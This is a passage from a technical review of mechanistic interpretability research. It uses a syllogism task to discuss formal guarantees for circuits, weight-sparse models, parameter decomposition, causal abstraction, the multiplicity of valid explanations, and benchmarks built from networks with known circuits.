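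Gross and colleagues found a similar connection across their networks, in which the query-key matrix is close to a single outer product. With the same method of proof, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks whose matrix was closer to an outer product. A tight guarantee from a short proof is therefore evidence that the explanation is accurate. The proof must be short because running the network on every input gives the tightest guarantee while treating the network as a black box.

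### When small errors add up

The main obstacle is the part of the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix used to compute the attention scores with a simpler one. Each replacement caused only a small error, but their worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

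If 1,000 errors of 0.01 have independent random signs, they typically add up to about 0.3, but if they all have the same sign, they add up to 10. The signs in a trained network may be effectively random, but proving this can take as much work as multiplying out the matrices.

This happened in networks with one layer, and Gross and colleagues suspect that errors will also compound across layers. They suggest that arguing about typical errors may be better than arguing about the worst ones, though such an argument would no longer be a strict proof. They also found no way to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

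### Guarantees for circuits

More recent work proves properties of circuits rather than accuracy. An ablation test compares a circuit with the full network only on particular inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount over a continuous range of inputs. They do this by joining the network to a copy of itself in which only the circuit is active, then running a verification program on the combined network.

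They tested this on small image networks, where the range is every image that differs slightly from a given one. Circuits selected by an ordinary sampling method kept their agreement across the whole range in only 10% to 47% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits selected with the verifier did so in every case and were only slightly larger. Finding a circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average with the verifier, and less than a second with sampling.

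A second guarantee is that the circuit still works when the rest of the network takes different values. In Hadad and colleagues' image networks, circuits that passed an ablation test like Kim and colleagues' often failed when the other components took other values they could actually have. When the ablation test used average values, only 33% to 63% of the circuits still worked after this change.

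It would be hard to apply this to the syllogism. Words are discrete, so any region that contains the embeddings of both "torvel" and "glip" also contains many vectors that belong to no word. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the largest models. The guarantee also covers only agreement between the circuit and the network, so it can hold even if both follow a shortcut.

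### What a proof of the syllogism would need

When the terms are letters, a proof can simply test every case. The prompt "All C are A. All A are B. Therefore, all C are" has 15,600 versions, one for each ordered triple of distinct letters, and a computer could run GPT-2 Medium on all of them within minutes. The model got many of Kim and colleagues' 90 prompts wrong, so at best one could prove a minimum accuracy.

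GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ ordered triples of distinct tokens. At 10,000 prompts per second, running them all would take 400 years. If we allow only 10,000 nouns, the number falls to about 10¹² and the time to three years, and many computers could share the work. But adding one irrelevant pair of premises with three new nouns multiplies the number of prompts by about 10¹² again.

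Even Guo and colleagues' small network has too many possible inputs to check one by one. Its vocabulary has only 30 tokens, but each prompt uses 15 of them, and there are about 2 × 10²⁰ ways to assign tokens to the 15 roles, before counting the possible orders of the premises. So a proof would have to use the structure of the weights.

It would have to establish this inequality:

> logit(B) − logit(t) > 0
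>
> for all different C, A and B, and for every token t other than B

Kim and colleagues' measure δ is the special case where t is A. The inequality is not enough to establish the rule, because a network that always copies the last noun of the second premise would satisfy it too. A second inequality has to cover prompts in which the middle term doesn't match, such as "All C are A. All Q are B." There B should have no real advantage over an unrelated word D:

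> logit(B) − logit(D) ≤ ε

For Guo and colleagues' network, the first inequality could be proved in three stages. In the second layer, the member C searches for a position that has C in its buffer. Let s₂(i, j) be the score when token i is searching and token j is in the buffer. The margin m₂ is the smallest lead that a match ever has:

> m₂ = the minimum of s₂(i, i) − s₂(i, j), for all i ≠ j

A prompt has 23 positions, so the right one competes with at most 22 others, and its attention weight is

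> w₂ ≥ e^(m₂) / (e^(m₂) + 22)

With a margin of 8, w₂ is at least 0.993. The query therefore receives almost pure A, plus at most 0.007 of other words. In the third layer, A searches for its own match. Let m₃ be the margin there, and let D₃ be the largest difference between any two scores for the same searching token. If the unwanted words favour a wrong position as strongly as possible, the right position still leads by

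> w₂ m₃ − (1 − w₂) D₃

If m₃ is 8 and D₃ is 10, this is about 7.87, so the attention weight w₃ on the right position is at least 0.992. The last stage has the same form. Let m_out be the smallest lead that copying a token gives its own logit over any other, and D_out the largest difference that copying any token makes between two logits:

> logit(B) − logit(t) ≥ w₃ m_out − (1 − w₃) D_out − r

The remainder r bounds the effect on the logits of everything else, such as the direct path from the query to the output. With m_out = 15 and D_out = 20, B leads by at least 14.7 − r, so the network answers every prompt correctly if r is below 14.7.

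These numbers are invented, but the real ones would come from three 30 × 30 tables, so the proof would need 2,700 entries instead of more than 10²⁰ prompts. The sketch assumes that the first layer copies perfectly, that position doesn't affect the scores in the later layers, and that the MLP layers do nothing. Dropping each assumption adds an error, and the proof has to allow for all these errors favouring the same wrong token. Zhang and colleagues could choose wide margins for the BERT whose weights they set by hand, but training may leave narrower ones.

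For GPT-2's vocabulary, each table would have 2.5 billion entries, which is still manageable. The remainder is the hard part because GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with MLPs, and Gross and colleagues' guarantees weakened quickly even in a single layer with no MLP. No proof of this kind for the syllogism seems to exist yet, even for a toy network.

### Training with most weights at zero

A network with fewer connections would have less to bound. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

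They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

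In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the whole circuit for this has nine connections. One unit in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to predict the correct closing mark.

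Another circuit comes close to our syllogism. In the prompt, a program creates a variable named "current" as either a set or a string, and the model later has to choose between ".add" for sets and "+=" for strings. The variable is C, being a set is A, and taking ".add" is B. The model gets the premise that C is A from the prompt, while the rule that every A is B is in its weights.

A head in the fourth layer copies the name "current" to the position of the set. When the name appears again, a head in the sixth layer matches it to the copy and retrieves the type, which the model uses to predict ".add". The first step resembles the copying into buffers in Guo and colleagues' network.

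Gao and colleagues believe that the model works this way, but they are less certain about this than about how it handles quotation marks. The heads use seven channels with 100 connections to the rest of the network. The variable has the same name in every example, so the result doesn't show that the circuit can match arbitrary names. The model also needs just two rules, because there are only two types.

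Reading the weights of a third circuit let Gao and colleagues predict a mistake on inputs that the circuit search hadn't used. The model decides whether a list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so they expected a long list to dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability.

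Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many of the remaining weights have a simple role across all text, not just on one task. They removed one MLP weight at a time, and a language model wrote a short rule for when its removal mattered. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to hold up on new text:

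| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
| --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network | 15.0% |
| a second sparse network, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| an ordinary network, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

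A more serious limit is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to catch up. The researchers have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. This is preliminary evidence that a sparse model could help to explain an existing network.

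### Splitting existing weights into simple parts

Bushnaq and colleagues split weight matrices into simple parts with a method from a family called parameter decomposition, which works on already trained networks. In the newest version, each part is an outer product, like the rules in the hand-set networks.

The earlier example with dogs and fish shows how this could recover a rule. Adding the outer products for "all dogs have lungs" and "all fish have gills" gave a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The same matrix is also the sum of two other outer products, one for each column:

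| | First part | Second part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split by rule | (1, 0), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8) |
| Split by column | (1, 0), (0.6, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 0.8) |

(Each pair of brackets is a row.) With the threshold at 0.8, the network assigns lungs to dogs and gills to fish. If we split the matrix by rule, one part is enough for each animal. If we split it by column, the fish vector (0.6, 0.8) gets a gills score of 0.36 from the first part and 0.64 from the second, so both parts are needed to pass the threshold. Parameter decomposition is designed to use as few active parts as possible, so it would produce the split by rule.

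The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) calls it impractical because it needs a lot of computing power and is sensitive to its settings. The paper's own method removes random combinations of parts during training to check which ones matter. It worked on slightly larger networks and recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks more accurately.

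The 2026 version searches for the most damaging combinations instead of random ones, and is the first that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a full language model. They split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these (about 2%) matter at each token position, which is still a lot to read.

The method also works on attention layers, where Bushnaq and colleagues note that some other methods have struggled. A model needs these layers to match a syllogism's premises in a prompt. *Interpreting LM Parameters*, the online version of their paper, reports that earlier work had already used parameter decomposition to find induction heads in a toy transformer. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) extends the approach to GPT-2 Small and two much larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B.

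Neither sparse training nor parameter decomposition seems to have produced a circuit for the syllogism. None of Gao and colleagues' 20 tasks is a syllogism. Parameter decomposition would face two difficulties.

In the discussion below the announcement by Bushnaq and colleagues, one participant wasn't sure that the decomposition method could yet separate two circuits that are both active on every token. If someone decomposed a network using only syllogisms, the search for the category and the search for the property would both be active on every prompt, so the data would need to include other problems, such as questions that require only one of the searches.

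The other difficulty is that a general rule can look complicated in the weights. To match any of 30 words with itself, a query-key matrix has to distinguish all 30, so it can't be a single outer product. A decomposition might return 30 parts, one for each word, such as "torvel" or "glip". Each part would be easy to read, but a reader would need all 30 to see that the network can match any word in its vocabulary.

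## When different circuits explain the same network

We can split the matrix of rules about dogs and fish by rule or by column. Explanations of whole networks can be ambiguous in the same way. Two explanations may pass every test researchers apply but disagree about which components matter or what those components compute.

### Swapping the middle term

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory, treats both as causal models, in which some variables determine others. The algorithm correctly describes the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network.

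For the syllogism, the algorithm could have one internal variable, M:

> M = the category that the membership premise gives for C
>
> answer = the property that the rule premises give for M

In the base prompt "C belongs to A. All A have B. All D have E. C has", M is A, so the answer is B. If we set M to D and leave everything else unchanged, the second line of the algorithm gives E.

To do the same in the network, we run it on a source prompt in which C belongs to D and record the activation that is supposed to hold M. We then insert this activation into the run on the base prompt. This is an interchange intervention. If the answer changes from B to E, the network's output matches the algorithm's.

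The source prompt needs some care. If it has the same rules as the base prompt, its own answer is E, so an activation that already held the answer would also produce E. Changing the properties and the order of the rules separates the possibilities:

| Source prompt | Activation holds the category | holds the position of the right rule | holds the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C belongs to D. All A have B. All D have E. | E | E | E |
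| C belongs to D. All D have F. All A have G. | E | B | F |

(B is also the result if the activation has no effect.)

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. According to the paper, the algorithm explains how the network behaves if the accuracy is 100%. Lower scores need to be compared with a baseline. For example, if half of the source prompts have the same category as the base prompt, a swap that does nothing scores 50%.

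The category may also involve many neurons that have other roles. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to apply a reversible function φ, called the alignment map, to the activation, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse. Distributed alignment search, which Rodriguez and colleagues used to look for category membership, trains φ until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers. Because φ is trained to pass the test, a high score is weaker evidence for the algorithm when φ is more flexible.

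### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. One network has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They searched in two directions. In one search, they ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network, kept those that got every answer right, and looked for every consistent way to read each circuit's units as logic gates. In the other, they took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of units that could implement those gates with 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

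| What passed | Number |
| --- | --- |
| circuits that compute XOR on their own | 85 |
| readings per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| combinations of a circuit and a reading | 45,543 |
| places for the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms passed, each in more than one place.

In another of their XOR networks, one unit can be read in more than one way. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are. With a cut-off of 0.321, the unit detects that neither input is 1, and with a cut-off of −0.003, it detects that the inputs aren't both 1. A second unit behaves similarly. XOR depends on both facts, and either unit can detect either one, so two explanations of the network contradict each other about what each unit does.

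The totals probably exaggerate the problem. If six connections make no difference, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to include or leave them out, and each counts as a different circuit. The two units may also be counting how many inputs are 1, which a search limited to true-or-false gates can't express. But Méloux and colleagues also left out some possibilities. Their circuit search, for example, didn't include gates spread over several units.

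Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one place for an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers.

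Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't necessarily help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two units both copy the input, and the output fires if either of them does. In our terms, both units detect that Lassie is a dog, and either is enough for the conclusion that she has lungs. Each unit is a minimal circuit by itself. To tell the descriptions apart, we have to hold one unit at 0 while the input is Lassie:

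| Intervention | Real output | First unit only | Second unit only | Both units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| first unit held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| second unit held at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the description that includes both units gives the real output in every row.

### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can repeat a search under slightly different conditions. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples used in the search with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

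*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits within the same model that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Someone who compared only the circuits' components would wrongly conclude that the model uses a different mechanism for each set of inputs.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is less reassuring. It varies seven reasonable analysis choices and finds circuits that aren't interchangeable. The two findings are compatible, because one concerns the choice of inputs and the other the choice of method. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of particular groups of neurons in three families of pretrained models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

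This matters for the syllogism circuit in GPT-2 Medium because the model often got the answer wrong. Kim and colleagues tested the circuit's attention heads on other prompts but didn't show that a new search on those prompts would find the same heads.

A circuit's properties also depend on the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit should be consistent across inputs and specific to its task, as well as necessary and sufficient. Circuits made of whole components were consistent but not specific, because they consisted largely of the same MLP layers whatever the task. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task but varied across inputs.

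### An alignment map that solves the problem itself

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any algorithm matches almost any network if φ can be any reversible function. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. The network must also have enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

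This is possible for the syllogism because each prompt has its own activation, so φ can identify the prompt and write its premises into separate coordinates. Replacing the category A with D gives the coordinates for "C belongs to D. All A have B. All D have E." The inverse map can then return whatever activation the network has on that prompt, which leads to the answer E.

This works in every layer, even one before the network has computed C's category, because the map computes the category itself. For the same reason, it would also work in a network that had memorised the answer to every prompt.

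To test whether training finds such maps in practice, Sutter and colleagues used a task like the one about Robert and the ring. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's internal variable records whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned, and the answer is the other person. Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with non-linear maps, which were small reversible neural networks, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

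With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect intervention accuracy at every stage of training. With rotations, intervention accuracy followed the model's progress much more closely and came near 100% only in the fully trained model.

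Flexible maps also erased apparent evidence of where in a network the algorithm was located. On a simpler task, which asks whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, rotations fitted the algorithm much worse in the third layer of a small network than in the first. Non-linear maps fitted it almost perfectly in all three layers. Even when the network's weights were random, non-linear maps reached over 80% in the first layer.

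The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new data. Accuracy was low when the test used names that weren't in the map's training data, so the successful maps had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find the giver.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting φ to linear maps rules out much of this, but not all. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can link two unrelated directions in a network so that they look like one variable.

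For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, u and s. The first records C's category, −1 for A and 1 for D, but nothing in the network reads it. The second is 0 on all our prompts, although other values of s would affect the answer. The network actually solves the problem elsewhere and gets a number t, which is −1 for A and 1 for D. Its preference for E over B is

> t + 3s

We now swap activations along the diagonal between u and s. The activation is (−1, 0) on the base prompt and (1, 0) on the source prompt. The difference is (2, 0), whose component along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this component to the base activation gives (0, 1), so the preference rises from −1 to 2 and the answer changes from B to E. The reverse swap lowers the preference from 1 to −2. Every swap matches the algorithm, even though the network never uses u.

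Removing both coordinates reveals this. The preference is then just t, and the network still answers every prompt correctly.

Sutter and colleagues found a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model adds 27 and 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so it has to carry a 1. Replacing this carry with the "no carry" from 18 plus 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers couldn't find a variable that does this using only a rotation, but they could using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates.

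Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. If the ones digits are random, 45% of sums need a carry, so accuracy should have fallen much further if those two dimensions held the model's only record of the carry. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so Sutter and colleagues treat this result as strong evidence rather than proof.

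They also trained a map on Pythia 1B that made verbs more likely to be plural when the subject was a woman, as in "the woman are". There is no reason for the model to contain such a rule. Rodriguez and colleagues' search for category membership could have a similar flaw, since it might link a direction that represents membership with an unrelated direction that makes "yes" more likely.

### Choosing among explanations

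One response to these results is to use only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no pretrained language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although some small recurrent networks do. Linear maps exclude the trivial matches in the 2025 theorem, but they could still produce parasite features, and they would miss any category that the network stores non-linearly.

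Simplicity is also hard to turn into a rule. Méloux and colleagues doubt that needing one more unit is a reason to reject an explanation, and in their experiments sparsity didn't single out one explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy. Complexity is still somewhat informative, since simpler maps became sufficient as the 410-million-parameter Pythia model learned the task about names.

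New inputs provide a better test. For the syllogism, one could train the map on some terms and test it on others, and also shuffle the rules. The false variable made from u and s always turns D into E. If the rules in the base prompt are "all A have E" and "all D have B", inserting D should produce B, but the false variable would still push the answer towards E. If a linear map passed this test on new terms, that would be good evidence that later layers can look up a rule for whatever category the map inserts. This wouldn't show that those layers normally read the category from the same coordinates, so removing those coordinates is a separate test.

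Méloux and colleagues suggest the broader requirement that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component. The example with two units that detect dogs shows the benefit, because each unit seems to be a complete explanation only if we ignore the other.

A more permissive reply is to accept several explanations if they serve their purpose. Physics, for example, has two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so some plurality is unavoidable. "The network looks up C's category" and "a head in the second layer copies the word after C" can both be true of Guo and colleagues' transformer.

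But this doesn't help when the explanations conflict at the same level. Whether a model applies the rule or suppresses the repeated word may not matter if we only want to predict its answers to valid syllogisms, but it does matter if we want to know whether the model will reject an invalid one.

### Networks with a known circuit

Researchers need networks with known mechanisms to test whether an interpretability method gives the right explanation. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention and MLP layers can do. A program for the syllogism could find the category stated for C, find the rule about that category, and output the property. We could then check whether a method recovers these steps from the compiled weights.

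Most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero. A method that listed every component with nonzero weights would do well on these networks, but it would return the whole network on GPT-2.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to contain known circuits. They started from interchange intervention training, the method of *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, which swaps internal values between inputs and rewards the network for giving the same answers as the algorithm under the matching swaps. This doesn't ensure that the network uses only the intended circuit, because it never tests the components outside it.

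Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function 3x + 2. For instance, a network could add up three units:

> 3x, x + 2 and −x

Let the first unit be the intended circuit. If x is 1, the output is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Replacing the first unit's value with its value for x = 5 gives 15 + 3 − 1 = 17, the same result as changing 3x in the algorithm. The circuit passes this test, but the other two units also depend on x. Replacing only the second unit's value with its value for x = 5 gives 3 + 7 − 1 = 9, although a unit outside the circuit shouldn't affect the output.

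Their stricter training also penalises the network if a swap outside the circuit changes the answer. They trained the main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on validation data. The resulting weights resembled those of ordinary trained networks much more than Tracr's weights do.

They then compared five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, was clearly better than subnetwork probing, although an earlier comparison on a few tasks had found little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of interventions from gradients. Its basic version did poorly, but another version did about as well as ACDC.

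In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) compiled a seven-layer transformer that solves 3-SAT, a harder version of the 2-SAT problem that Palumbo and colleagues studied, with three statements in each clause instead of two. The network writes out its steps as it guesses truth values, deduces what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. In a single pass, it makes deductions from all the clauses at once.

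Pan and colleagues built this network to study what transformers can compute, but it could also serve as a test for interpretability methods. A method that works should let researchers find where the network compares the current truth values with the clauses, and change a deduction by changing one of those values.

### Why recovering a planted circuit is not enough

If a method fails to find a known circuit, that is strong evidence against the method. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuits in their small networks won't give accurate results in large language models. Finding those circuits is much weaker evidence that a method will work in a language model, partly because each small network performs only one task. A language model uses the same heads for many tasks and may contain several routes to the same answer. The stricter training removes alternative routes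 by design, and with them much of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found.

The way researchers plant a circuit can also favour some methods over others. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients were very small in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Intervention-based methods may have had an advantage, since the training used interventions to shape the circuits.

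Even for the known circuits, which components appear to matter depends on the test. Gupta and colleagues found that only components inside the circuits mattered when they replaced outputs with averages, but that some components outside the circuits also mattered when they set outputs to zero. They suggest that the circuits may not describe their networks entirely accurately, though many researchers consider setting outputs to zero unreliable.

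Pan and colleagues' work shows another gap between compiled and trained networks. They trained new transformers on written solutions in the style of their compiled solver. These transformers transferred well to differently generated problems with the same number of variables, but not to problems with more variables. Both kinds of network write similar-looking steps, but the trained ones may have learned a different way to produce them. Someone using a method that correctly explains the compiled solver could therefore wrongly attribute its algorithm to a trained network.

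A better benchmark for the syllogism would include two networks trained to give the same answers on ordinary valid prompts, one that follows the middle term and one that suppresses repeated words. A method that finds a middle-term lookup in both would be wrong about the second, even if it recovers every head in the first.
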